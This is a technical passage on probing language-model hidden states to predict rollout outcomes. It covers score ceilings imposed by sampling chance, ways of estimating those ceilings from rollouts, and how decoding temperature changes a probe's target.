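Hard labels are also an unreliable guide to correctness. *GenPRM* (2025) reports that many steps are wrong even though some rollout from them reaches the right answer. It proposes dividing the success rate after a step by the rate before it. In the toy generator, this ratio is 0.9/0.36 = 2.5 for drawing B and 0 for drawing A. A step that cuts the success rate from 0.5 to 0.1 has a ratio of 0.2, but its hard label from 8 rollouts is still more likely to be 1 than 0. Lucky guesses can also inflate hard labels. Random guessing on a four-option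 question produces at least one correct answer in 8 tries 90% of the time.

### Graded properties

For a numerical property, the mean no longer determines how prefixes rank by their best result. Suppose every completion of prefix P scores 6, while completions of prefix Q score 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The expected best score among $n$ rollouts from Q is $10(1 - 0.9^n)$.

| Target | Prefix P | Prefix Q |
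|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 1 |
| Expected best of 8 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Expected best of 9 | 6 | 6.1 |
| Expected best of 16 | 6 | 8.1 |
| True maximum | 6 | 10 |

P has the higher average, but Q has the higher maximum. The expected best of $n$ becomes higher for Q at $n = 9$. No transformation of the mean could reproduce this reversal, so a probe trained to predict the mean can't replace one trained to predict the best of 16.

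The best of $n$ also understates the true maximum unless the rollouts include the best ending. The size of this error differs between prefixes, so adding the same constant to every label can't correct it. With nine rollouts, the average error is zero for P and 3.9 for Q. If an experimenter draws 8 rollouts from some prefixes and 16 from others, the labels will also differ because of the number of rollouts. Q's average label would be 5.7 with 8 rollouts and 8.1 with 16.

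When some prefixes have more rollouts than others, the experimenter can choose one value of $k$ and estimate the expected best of $k$ for each prefix. The unbiased estimator for yes-or-no outcomes extends to this case. Sort the $n$ results from lowest to highest as $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(n)}$, and average the maximum over all groups of $k$:

$$\hat{M}_k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, x_{(i)}$$

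The result $x_{(i)}$ is the maximum of a group of $k$ when the other $k-1$ members come from the $i-1$ results below it. Of the ten molecules from the first section, seven have a drug-likeness of 0.2, two have 0.5 and one has 0.9. In groups of three, the maximum is 0.9 with probability 0.30, 0.5 with probability 0.41 and 0.2 with probability 0.29. The expected best of three is therefore 0.53, compared with a mean of 0.33.

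Noisy scoring has the opposite effect and inflates the maximum, because taking the highest score favours completions whose errors happen to be positive. If each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the best of nine measurements from P averages 7.5, although every completion has a true score of 6. For Q the average is 6.8, so the noise puts P back in first place. Measuring the winning completion again and recording only the second result removes this inflation if the errors are random. If the score comes from a fixed model that always gives the same error for the same molecule, the experimenter needs a different scoring method.

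For yes-or-no properties, the equivalent problem is a grader that sometimes accepts wrong answers. If it accepts 2% of them, a prefix that never leads to a correct answer has a 15% chance of appearing to succeed at least once in 8 tries, and a 64% chance in 50.

### When a reasoning attempt becomes unrecoverable

Text has no rules that make an ending impossible, so Subhnil and colleagues define recoverability by success rate. Their two Qwen3 models attempted 35,854 mathematics problems, usually four times each. They then sampled rollouts from points along the wrong solutions, 28,699 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 24,871 for the 8-billion-parameter one. A rate below their threshold of 0.1 means no successes in 8 rollouts, or at most one in 16.

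"Unrecoverable" means only that sampling rarely or never succeeded, and a few rollouts can easily miss a rare success. The test can also wrongly label a prefix recoverable, because it counts a rollout that reaches the right answer through an invalid argument as a success.

The researchers' best reachable value is the maximum along one sampled solution, not over all completions, so the prefix does not always determine it. At the toy prefix, it is 0.9 for the 6% of failed runs that draw B and 0.36 for the rest. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average over these failed runs, 0.39, which is not the value for any of them.

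Subhnil and colleagues prove that exact prediction from a prefix is possible only if the best reachable value is the same for all the wrong solutions that share the prefix. The value can be the same even when the outcome is random. For example, if the success rate stays at 0.5 until the model draws its final answer, the best reachable value is always 0.5. The researchers did not measure how much the value varies in their data, so they can't use the proof to explain their probes' errors.

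Their first probe, trained on final results, is a four-layer transformer with about 16 million parameters, far larger than a linear probe. It reads the hidden states of all steps so far. A wrong solution counts as missed if the probe gives it at least a 0.5 probability of being correct at the end.

| Kind of failure | Share of wrong solutions, 4B | Share of wrong solutions, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
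|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Ruined by one step | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

Starting prospects don't explain why the probe misses ruined solutions more often than near misses. Among the larger model's solutions with a best reachable value above 0.75 at the start, the probe still missed 82% of the ruined ones and 48% of the near misses. Length, answer position and difficulty do account for much of the original difference. Controlling for these as well shrank the gap to 12.5 percentage points for the larger model and 3.7 for the smaller.

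Training on final results doesn't fully explain the pattern either. An ideal probe trained this way would predict the success rate at each prefix. At the last tested point, the measured rate is above 0.1 for near misses and at most 0.1 for ruined solutions, so the ideal probe would generally score near misses higher. But both kinds end in a wrong answer and are labeled 0, so a real probe can learn the difference only from correct solutions with similar hidden states. One possible explanation is that a ruined solution has settled firmly on a wrong answer and so resembles a correct solution more than a near miss does. The researchers did not test this.

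The second probe kept the final result as the label for correct solutions and used rollout success rates only for wrong ones. These labels separate ruined solutions from near misses. This probe reversed the order of the scores in both models. The probability that a ruined solution scored higher than a near miss fell from 0.76 to 0.40 for the larger model and from 0.67 to 0.36 for the smaller.

Subhnil and colleagues think the new labels caused the reversal, but other differences between the probes may have contributed. The second probe could use later steps when scoring a step. It gave more weight to prefixes with more rollouts, and it trained for a fixed number of passes through the data instead of stopping early. Training the first probe design on the second set of labels would help isolate the labels' effect, but the researchers did not run that experiment.

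They also trained a classifier to distinguish capability gaps from ruined solutions in failed attempts. Its inputs were transcoder activations, which re-express part of the network's computation as a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. The AUROC was 0.72 for the larger model and 0.67 for the smaller, compared with 0.67 and 0.62 for the best baselines that didn't use hidden states. The same classifier on ordinary hidden states reached 0.65 and 0.58, below those baselines.

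The final task was to find the step that made a solution unrecoverable. This step usually comes late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. The length rule therefore picks the step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length, with the fraction fitted on other problems. For the smaller model, the researchers trained a probe directly on the labeled steps and tested it on 2,289 solutions. In the better of two training setups, the probe came within two steps of the label 46.3% of the time on average, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. None of ten training runs beat the rule. For the larger model, they tested only a probe trained on success rates, which scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the length rule.

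The probe for the smaller model read the finished solution, so the limit on what a prefix determines does not apply to it. Averaging five trained probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of the two setups, so the probe also picked up some information beyond length. Two problems with the data may have hidden more of this information. Because of an indexing error, the saved hidden states came from earlier tokens than intended, and for about half of the solutions the state saved for the last step belonged to an earlier step. The step labels are also noisy, and the best score any predictor could reach against them is unknown.

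Another search used rollout success rates instead of a probe. On a separate set of ruined solutions from the smaller model, it came within two steps of the label in 80.4% of cases and checked only 6.6 prefixes per solution. But it reused the stored success rates that had defined the labels, so the result doesn't show how often a search with fresh rollouts would find the same step.

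## How chance after the prefix limits a probe's score

Because random draws after the prefix help decide the outcome, even a predictor given the exact success rate of every prefix would be wrong about some runs. The best score it could get is the score ceiling. An accuracy of 75% is hard to interpret without that ceiling, because the probe could be missing most of the available information or none of it.

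### The best possible scores

Let $p(s)$ be the probability that a run from prefix $s$ has a given yes-or-no property. This probability equals the expected outcome $V(s)$. Given $p(s)$, nothing else about the prefix can improve a forecast of a single run, so each ceiling on a probe's score depends only on how $p$ varies over the test prefixes.

The most accurate forecast at each prefix is the more likely outcome, which occurs with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. Squared error is lowest when the forecast is $p$ itself, and the remaining error is $p(1-p)$. Averaging over prefixes gives

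$$\text{accuracy} \le \mathbb{E}[\max(p, 1-p)], \qquad \text{squared error} \ge \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variance in outcomes that the predictions explain, or one minus the mean squared error divided by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. Since $\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the probability that $Y = 1$ given the prefix, $R^2$ can't exceed $\mathrm{Var}(p)/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$.

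Ranking prefixes by $p$ gives the highest possible AUROC. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* proves this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on optimal statistical tests. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) adds that any scorer that reaches this maximum must rank each prefix above every prefix with a lower $p$.

To find the ceiling itself, take two independent test prefixes with success probabilities $p$ and $p'$. The chance that the first run succeeds and the second fails is $p(1-p')$, and the chance of the reverse is $p'(1-p)$. The difference between these is $p - p'$, so putting the prefix with the larger probability on top is right more often than not. Averaging over all pairs, with $\bar p$ as the overall success rate, gives

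$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}|p - p'|}{4\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Then $\max(p, 1-p)$ averages 3/4 and $p(1-p)$ averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The variance of $p$ is 1/12 and the variance of the outcomes is 1/4, so the $R^2$ ceiling is 1/3. Two random values of $p$ differ by 1/3 on average, which gives an AUROC of 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833. The lowest log loss is $-2\int_0^1 p \ln p \, dp = 0.5$ nats.

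| Best possible score | $p$ uniform from 0 to 1 | $p$ always 0.1 or 0.9, equally often | $p$ always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 90% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.833 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| $R^2$ | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.167 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Log loss (nats) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Half of all runs succeed in both columns, so the overall success rate doesn't determine the ceiling. A probe with 75% accuracy reaches the ceiling in the first column but falls well short of it in the second.

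Real tasks can be more predictable than any of these. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran 16 language models five times on each of a set of programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. That share would be 33% if $p$ were uniform and 59% if it were always 0.1 or 0.9. Most values of $p$ in this study must therefore be close to 0 or 1, so chance would lower the accuracy of a probe on the prompt by only a few points.

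Even the best possible probe can also be no more accurate than one that always predicts the same outcome. If half of the prefixes succeed 5% of the time and the other half 35%, failure is more likely than success for every prefix. The highest achievable accuracy is therefore 80%, which a probe also reaches by always predicting failure. AUROC can still show that a probe distinguishes the two groups, because it measures how well the probe ranks prefixes, and its ceiling here is 0.73.

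Rebalancing a dataset can change the accuracy ceiling but not the AUROC ceiling. In the uniform case, discarding half of the successes at random raises the accuracy ceiling from 75% to 77.8%, while the AUROC ceiling stays at 0.833.

### Perfect probes with low scores

These ceilings apply when the experimenter scores the probe against realized outcomes. A probe that outputs $p$ has no error when scored against the true values of $p$.

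For $R^2$ there is an exact conversion between the two ways of scoring. The chance term in the squared error is the same for every probe, so

$$R^2_{\text{outcomes}} = R^2_{p} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

In the uniform case, a probe that explains 20% of the variance in outcomes explains 0.2/(1/3) = 60% of the variance in success probabilities. Accuracy and AUROC have no equally simple conversion.

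Scoring against the average of $K$ rollouts falls between these two cases. If $p$ is uniform, the highest possible $R^2$ is $K/(K+2)$, which is 0.71 for 5 rollouts and 0.96 for 50. The corresponding correlations are the square roots, 0.85 and 0.98. GPT-OSS-20B's labels used only 5 rollouts per question, compared with 50 for the other models, which would have lowered a probe's correlation by about 14%. This is too little to explain a drop from 0.64 to 0.40, although the true success rates may not have been uniform.

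A probe's error can be smaller than the variation between single runs when the probe is scored against the median of several runs. Wang and colleagues scored their probes against the median length of 16 responses to each prompt. On mathematics prompts, their best probe was off by 30.4 tokens on average, while a single response from Qwen typically differed from its prompt's median by 32.9 tokens.

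### Ceilings later in a run

As the generator writes more tokens, less of the outcome depends on chance, so the ceilings generally rise. At the toy prefix, the best accuracy is 64%. After one more token, 60% of runs have drawn A or C and will certainly fail, and the other 40% have drawn B and succeed with probability 0.9. The best accuracy is now 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96%.

The AUROC ceiling starts at 0.5, because all the runs share one prefix, and rises to 0.97. A probe whose AUROC improves from token to token may therefore be extracting a constant share of a growing amount of available information.

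A practical probe may be unable to reach the ceiling, which is the score of a predictor with unlimited time. Calculating $p$ exactly could take more computation than generating the answer. Changing the temperature also changes $p$, so a ceiling measured under one decoding setting doesn't apply to another.

### Numerical properties

For a numerical property, the lowest squared error a probe can reach is the average variance of the outcome within a prefix, so its $R^2$ can be at most $\mathrm{Var}(V)/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. The lowest absolute error it can reach is the average distance between an outcome and the median outcome for its prefix.

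In speculative decoding, a fast drafter proposes a block of tokens and the main model accepts some of them. *Vision Is Not Overhead* (2026) treats the number accepted as roughly geometric, like the number of heads before the first tail. A geometric count with mean $\mu$ has variance $\mu(1+\mu)$, so a count with a mean of 2 tokens has a standard deviation of 2.4. The estimated $R^2$ ceilings were very low, at 0.11 for image captioning, 0.14 for questions about text in photographs and 0.19 for questions about documents.

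Those numbers apply to predictors whose only input is an entropy value, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. A probe on the full hidden state could exceed them, because two rounds with the same entropy may still have different outcome probabilities. The highest achievable score depends on the input as well as the target.

### Estimating a ceiling from rollouts

Experimenters rarely know $p$, so they have to estimate it from rollouts. Averaging $\max(\hat p, 1-\hat p)$ over the test prefixes, where $\hat p$ is the share of $K$ rollouts that succeed, overstates the accuracy ceiling. With one rollout per prefix, $\hat p$ is always 0 or 1, so the estimate is 100% for any task. The error shrinks with more rollouts, but chance still makes some outcomes look more certain than they are. If every prefix is a fair coin flip, the true ceiling is 50%, but 8 rollouts per prefix give an average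 estimate of 63.7%.

A second method underestimates the ceiling instead. It forecasts the majority outcome of the $K$ rollouts, breaking ties at random, and scores that forecast on one further rollout. Because the forecast doesn't use the extra rollout, it can't beat the ceiling on average, and it falls short whenever the majority outcome isn't the more likely one. The true ceiling therefore lies between the two methods' estimates, apart from sampling error in the averages. The same approach gives a range for AUROC, where treating the success share as $p$ produces the high estimate and using it to rank fresh runs produces the low one.

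In the uniform case, every number of successes from 0 to $K$ is equally likely. With 2 rollouts, for example, $\hat p$ is 0, 0.5 or 1, and the accuracy estimate is (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 83.3%.

| Rollouts per prefix | Accuracy, shares in the formula | Accuracy, majority scored on a fresh rollout | AUROC, shares in the formula | AUROC, shares used to rank fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 66.7% | 1.00 | 0.667 |
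| 2 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 0.944 | 0.722 |
| 8 | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.870 | 0.796 |
| 16 | 76.5% | 73.5% | 0.853 | 0.814 |
| 50 | 75.5% | 74.5% | 0.840 | 0.827 |
| True ceiling | 75% | 75% | 0.833 | 0.833 |

A probe at 74% accuracy is one point below the ceiling, but with 8 rollouts, one method would put it almost four points below and the other almost two points above. From 2 rollouts on, the true accuracy in these rows lies exactly halfway between the two estimates, but this is specific to the uniform case. If $p$ is always 0.1 or 0.9, few rollouts are enough because the majority is almost always right, and the estimates with 8 rollouts are 90.01% and 89.8%.

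Researchers have also studied this formula using human labels for images and text instead of rollouts. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach, by averaging $\min(p, 1-p)$. It proves that the estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are exact and generally biased if they are noisy. Its remedy is to average the measured probability of the less likely class, so that random errors cancel, but this requires knowing which class is more likely for each item. With rollouts, the more likely outcome is usually unknown. The majority method above chooses it from some rollouts and measures on others, so it is biased only because the choice can be wrong.

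Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, show that averaging $m$ labels per item can only understate the Bayes error on average, and so only overstate the accuracy ceiling. At an item with probability $p$, the bias is at most the smaller of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{m\,|2p-1|} \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2m}}$$

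where $\pi$ is the number 3.14 rather than a policy. Far from $p = 0.5$, the bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/m$. At exactly 0.5, only the slower bound applies, so halving it takes four times as many labels. If every $p$ is at least $c$ away from 0.5, the bias is at most $(1-4c^2)/(8cm)$. For probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, $c$ is 0.4 and the limit is $0.1125/m$, or 1.4 percentage points with 8 rollouts. The actual bias in that example was about 0.01 points, so the guarantee is cautious.

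In simulations with 10 to 1,000 labels per item, the bias fell roughly as $m^{-0.91}$ for two partly overlapping classes and as $m^{-0.50}$ for classes that overlapped completely. Both rates agree well with the theory.

For 10,000 images with about 50 labels each, sorted into animals and other things, Ushio and colleagues calculate that the newer bound limits the bias to 0.00276, compared with 0.557 for the earlier bound. (The formula in Ishida and colleagues' paper has an extra factor of 2 under a square root and gives 0.415, which is still too large to be useful because the error rate can't exceed 0.5.) Ushio and colleagues get 0.00276 by assuming that the Bayes error is at most 0.0005, the error rate of an existing classifier. An experimenter without such an accurate classifier would get a looser bound.

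### Squared error needs only two rollouts

The bias has an exact correction for squared error. With $K$ rollouts, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ averages $\frac{K-1}{K}\,p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p(1-\hat p)$$

is an unbiased estimate of $p(1-p)$. Without the correction, 8 rollouts in the uniform case would give a lowest squared error of 0.146 instead of 0.167. With a single rollout, the estimate is undefined (zero divided by zero).

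With two rollouts, the corrected value is 0.5 if they disagree and 0 if they agree. The lowest possible squared error is therefore half the rate at which two rollouts from the same prefix disagree. In the uniform case they disagree a third of the time, so the minimum is 1/6. Two rollouts from each of 1,000 prefixes would estimate this minimum with a standard error of about 0.007. The $R^2$ ceiling is one minus the ratio of this minimum to the variance of the outcomes.

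No such correction can work for accuracy at every $p$, because the average of any estimate based on $K$ rollouts is a polynomial in $p$, and $\max(p, 1-p)$ has a corner at 0.5, which no polynomial has. With few rollouts per prefix, reporting squared error or $R^2$ next to its ceiling is better than relying on accuracy.

### Agreement between halves

An experimenter can estimate the highest correlation a probe could reach by splitting each prefix's rollouts in half. With 16 rollouts per prefix, the experimenter averages each group of eight and correlates the two averages across prefixes to get the split-half agreement $r$. The Spearman–Brown formula, $R = 2r/(1+r)$, converts $r$ into the reliability of the 16-rollout average. No predictor that sees only the prefix should have a correlation above $\sqrt R$ with that average. In the uniform case, $r$ is 0.8, so $R$ is 0.89 and the highest possible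 correlation is 0.94.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) uses this method to distinguish a weak predictor from an unpredictable target. The paper studies which hard mathematics problems a language model gets better at during further training. Duan evaluated eighteen trained versions of two base models and split the training runs, rather than the rollouts, into halves. On the problems used to compare predictors, the ceilings were 0.95 and 0.91. The best predictor available before training was a larger model's success rate on the same problem, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.45. Dividing the squared correlations by $R$ shows that this predictor accounted for 30% and 24% of the explainable variance.

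Most of the shortfall therefore came from weak predictors rather than random gains. The gains of an existing trained version of the same base model support this, because they predicted a new run's gains better than all the earlier signals combined (0.52 against 0.33 for one base model, and 0.34 against 0.17 for the other).

Shared errors can inflate this kind of ceiling. Duan calculated every gain by subtracting the same estimate of the base model's success rate, so an error in that estimate appeared in both halves and made them agree more. Using separate estimates lowered the ceilings for independent runs from 0.89 to 0.80 and from 0.90 to 0.84. The same problem would arise if some rollouts appeared in both groups.

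### Estimates that can't be trusted

Having few labels per item can make an estimated ceiling nearly useless. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied a collection of texts, each with emotion labels from about three people. With seven emotion categories, the estimated lowest possible error ranged from 0.258 to 0.391 depending on the statistical method. Across all the estimates, the unavoidable share of one classifier's error ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, so the same classifier could appear far from its ceiling or slightly past it. Inoshita concludes only that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable.

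Inoshita also used separate groups of annotators to estimate the ceiling and to score the classifier. The equivalent for a probe is to leave the test outcome out of the rollouts used to estimate the ceiling. Otherwise the same chance outcome affects both the ceiling and the probe's score.

The probe's own predictions can't replace the rollouts in the formula, even if the probe is well calibrated. Ushio and colleagues point out that predicting 0.5 for every item is perfectly calibrated when the classes are balanced, even if each item's class is certain. The formula then gives a best accuracy of 50% instead of 100%. In the earlier example of two prefixes with the same hidden state and success rates of 0.36 and 0.9, the calibrated prediction is 0.63, which gives a ceiling of 63%. The probe's accuracy is also 63%, so it appears to be the best possible, but the true ceiling is (0.64 + 0.9)/2 =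 77%.

The rollouts also have to match the test runs in policy, length limit and grading. In the image dataset, people had labelled small, blurry versions of the pictures, which made the classes look less certain than they were. As a result, an uncorrected estimate of the lowest possible error was higher than the 0.05% error of an actual classifier. A probe scoring above its estimated ceiling similarly suggests mismatched rollouts or leaked test data, unless the test set is small enough for chance to explain the gap. With 200 test runs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

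Grading mistakes also put a ceiling on a probe's score. If every prefix had a certain outcome but the grader reversed 10% of the labels at random, the apparent success rates would be 0.1 and 0.9, and a perfect probe would have an AUROC of 0.90 with balanced classes. Randomly reversing 10% of the resulting labels would lower it to 0.82. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) notes that random label errors distort measured AUROC but leave a random classifier at 0.5. Noisy grading therefore makes good and bad probes look more alike. A ceiling estimated from rollouts scored by the same grader includes the effect of these mistakes, but the rollouts can't show how much of the apparent chance comes from the generator and how much from the grader.

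### A measured ceiling for response length

Merzouk and colleagues measured a ceiling for their length probe, using Llama-3.1-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems. They drew ten extra completions per problem with the same sampling settings (temperature 0.7) used for the probe's data. A completion's length differed by an average of 34.8 tokens from the median length of the other nine, and by 30.0 tokens from the median of all ten.

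These numbers bracket the lowest possible error in the same way as the two accuracy estimates. The estimate of 34.8 is too high because the median of nine completions only approximates the true median. The estimate of 30.0 is too low because the median of all ten is calculated partly from the length being predicted. The probe's error of 42.3 tokens was between 1.22 and 1.41 times the lowest possible error.

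| Predictor | Average error (tokens) | Share of the distance from the constant guess to 34.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same length for every prompt | 58.7 | 0% |
| Prompt length and words | 50.5 | 34% |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 42.3 | 69% |
| Median of nine other completions | 34.8 | 100% |

The 69% figure is at the favourable end of the range. The probe covers 57% of the distance when measured against 30.0 tokens instead. Either way, the probe is much closer to the limit than its raw error suggests, and it does about twice as well as a prediction from the prompt's wording alone.

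The remaining gap of 7.5 to 12.3 tokens has several possible sources, including the mismatch between the squared-error training and the absolute-error score. The countdown task rules out the explanation that a linear probe can't extract a length precisely. The probe's error there was 5.3 tokens, compared with 150 for a constant guess, so a linear probe can extract a length quite precisely when the hidden state contains one.

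The other models and datasets have no measured spread, so their errors are harder to compare. On the same mathematics problems, the probe's error for Olmo-3-7B was 80.5 tokens, almost twice Llama's. But the constant guess's error was also nearly twice as high, at 116.2 tokens, and Olmo's lengths may vary more between runs of the same prompt. Merzouk and colleagues also excluded completions that reached 1,024 tokens. This removed less than 1% of Llama's completions on school mathematics but 31% to 37.5% on a set of long reasoning problems. A ceiling for that set would apply only to responses that finish within the limit.

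Results from a second probe, which predicted the remaining length after every token, show that some of the uncertainty from chance is resolved as the text grows. For Llama on school mathematics, this probe's average error was 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for taking the first probe's prediction at the end of the prompt and subtracting one for each token generated. The states inside the response therefore held information that the first probe hadn't provided, and at least some of it was presumably about choices made during generation.

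The word "Wait" often comes just before a model reconsiders its answer. It appeared 55 times in 1,287 responses from Qwen3-4B. The probe's prediction of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average at that word, compared with a fall of 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. If sampling decides whether the model writes "Wait", a probe on the prompt can at best predict how likely the word is. The rise may partly reflect a learned association with the word itself, because the comparison didn't control for the token at each position.

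### Why a probe falls short

A probe's squared error against realized outcomes is the sum of three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[(g(h)-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid h)] + \mathbb{E}\big[(g(h) - \mathbb{E}[p \mid h])^2\big]$$

Three things limit a probe's score: the chance that remains after the prefix, the information about $p$ missing from the hidden state, and the probe's failure to make the best use of that state. The last is large when the probe is too simple for the way the network encodes the information or has had too little training data.

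The two prefixes that share a hidden state succeed 36% and 90% of the time. A badly trained probe that outputs 0.5 for both has a squared error of 0.25.

| Cause | Contribution | Measurement that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance after the prefix | 0.160 | Repeated rollouts from each test prefix |
| Information missing from the hidden state | 0.073 | Predictors given more of the prefix, such as other layers, other positions or the text |
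| Probe too simple or undertrained | 0.017 | Larger probes and more training data on the same hidden states |

The rollouts have to come first because the other two measurements only compare predictors and can't show how much a probe could improve. Subtracting the corrected estimate of $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ from the probe's squared error leaves the sum of the other two terms. If this remainder is close to zero, no better probe or additional layer will help. In the example it is 0.09, so more than a third of the error is avoidable in principle. Absolute errors don't add up in this way, so the 7.5 to 12.3 tokens in the length experiment are only a gap, not the sum of two separate causes.

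To test the probe, the experimenter keeps the hidden states fixed and changes only the probe or the size of its training set. If the held-out error keeps falling as the training set grows, the probe needs more data. If a small neural network does better than a linear probe on the same states, the states contain information that the linear probe couldn't extract.

A larger probe that brings no improvement is only weak evidence that the hidden state lacks the information, because a still larger probe might find it. A stronger test is to add the states from other layers. If this reduces the error well below that of any probe on the original layer, that layer probably lacks some of the information. When Merzouk and colleagues probed Qwen3-4B for remaining length, the probe on all layers together had a lower error than the probe on any single layer. The combined probe also has many more weights,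 so this result doesn't fully separate the effect of the added information from the effect of probe size. A larger probe on the best single layer would make the comparison fairer.

*THEIA* (2026) can calculate the effect of missing information exactly, because its network evaluates artificial logic problems. Each of four inputs is unknown with probability 0.15, and a given stage of the network has access to only some of them. Suppose a probe must predict whether any of the four is unknown, at a stage with access to two. If either of those two is unknown, the answer is yes; otherwise, the better guess is no. The best possible accuracy is therefore $1 - 0.85^2 + 0.85^4$, or about 80%, however large the probe. To test whether its probes were too simple, the paper also made them three times as deep, which raised accuracy by at most 0.12 percentage points.

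No such calculation is available for a language model reasoning about mathematics, and the measurements that could replace it are often missing. Subhnil and colleagues' correctness probe has an AUROC of 0.81, but they can't divide its shortfall among the three causes because they sampled rollouts only from wrong solutions. Estimating a ceiling for this probe would require rollouts from correct solutions too. Their indexing error may also have deprived the probe of information. Re-extracting the states at the intended tokens and retraining the same probe would show how much of the shortfall came from using states at the wrong tokens.

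## How temperature, greedy decoding and beam search change the result

The decoding setting changes the policy, and therefore the outcome that a probe should predict. It doesn't change the hidden state at a fixed prefix, because temperature, greedy decoding and beam search are applied after the network has computed its next-token probabilities. A probe therefore makes the same prediction for a prefix in every setting, so if the correct answer is 0.36 in one setting and 0 in another, the probe must be wrong in at least one of them. This means a probe's score is hard to interpret without knowing which decoding setting produced its labels.

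When prefixes come from the middle of a run, the setting also affects which prefixes occur. At a low temperature, for example, few runs contain an improbable token. To isolate the setting's effect on the labels, an experimenter should collect one set of prefixes and complete each one under every setting.

### Temperature

Dividing the logits by $T$ raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the toy generator, only B followed by its more likely continuation has the property. At $T = 0.5$, the first-step probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01 before rescaling, so B has probability 0.16/0.42 = 0.38. Its more likely continuation has probability 0.81/0.82 = 0.99, and the expected outcome is the product, 0.38.

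| Setting | Probability of B | Probability of the right continuation after B | Expected outcome | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 71% |
| T = 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 64% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 62% |
| T = 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 71% |
| T = 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

As the temperature falls, the expected outcome rises to a peak near $T = 0.6$ and then drops to zero. The successful ending requires B, the second most probable token, at the first step and the most probable token at the second. Lowering the temperature always makes the required second token more probable. At the first step, B initially gains a little probability from C, but below about $T = 0.9$ it loses more to A than it gains from C.

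The expected outcome is 0.29 at both $T = 2$ and $T = 0.25$. At $T = 0.25$, the first token almost completely determines the outcome, but at $T = 2$, a run that draws B still fails a quarter of the time. A probe that reads the model one token later would therefore have very different targets at the two temperatures.

Discarding improbable tokens also changes the target. Top-p sampling, a common way to do this, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $p$ and draws only from those. At $T = 1$, a $p$ of 0.95 discards nothing in the successful branch, and the expected outcome stays at 0.36. A $p$ of 0.85 removes C and the less likely continuation of B, which raises the expected outcome to 0.44, higher than is possible by changing temperature alone.

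Orly and colleagues found the same single peak in real models, on programming tasks, mathematics problems and questions about what characters in a story believe. If greedy decoding solves a question, the success rate is 1 at temperature zero and falls as the temperature rises. If greedy decoding fails, the rate starts at 0, rises to a peak and then falls. All but a negligible share of questions followed one of these two patterns. The lowest temperature they sampled was 0.075, so the rates at temperature zero are inferred from the fact that greedy decoding has only one output.

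Success rates peak at different temperatures for different questions, so changing the temperature can reverse how two questions rank by success rate. For example, a second prefix might have four possible endings, a good one with probability 0.34 and three bad ones with 0.22 each. At $T = 1$, the toy prefix succeeds more often than this one (0.36 against 0.34). At $T = 0.5$, it succeeds less often (0.38 against 0.44), and under greedy decoding it always fails while the second prefix always succeeds. A probe that ranked the two correctly at $T = 1$ would rank them wrongly at the other two settings.

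Orly and colleagues call a temperature efficient for a question if the success rate at that temperature is at least half its peak. Harder questions have narrower efficient ranges and share fewer efficient temperatures, although both trends are gradual. Orly and colleagues did not test probes, but their results suggest that a probe trained at one temperature would make more ranking mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones when the temperature changes.

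### Greedy labels and near-ties

Greedy decoding gives each prefix a single completion, so a probe could in principle score 100%. But the label can depend on a tiny difference in probability. If A had probability 0.451 and B 0.449, greedy decoding would choose A and fail. Moving 0.002 of probability from A to B would make it choose B and succeed, while the expected outcome at $T = 1$ would rise by only 0.0018.

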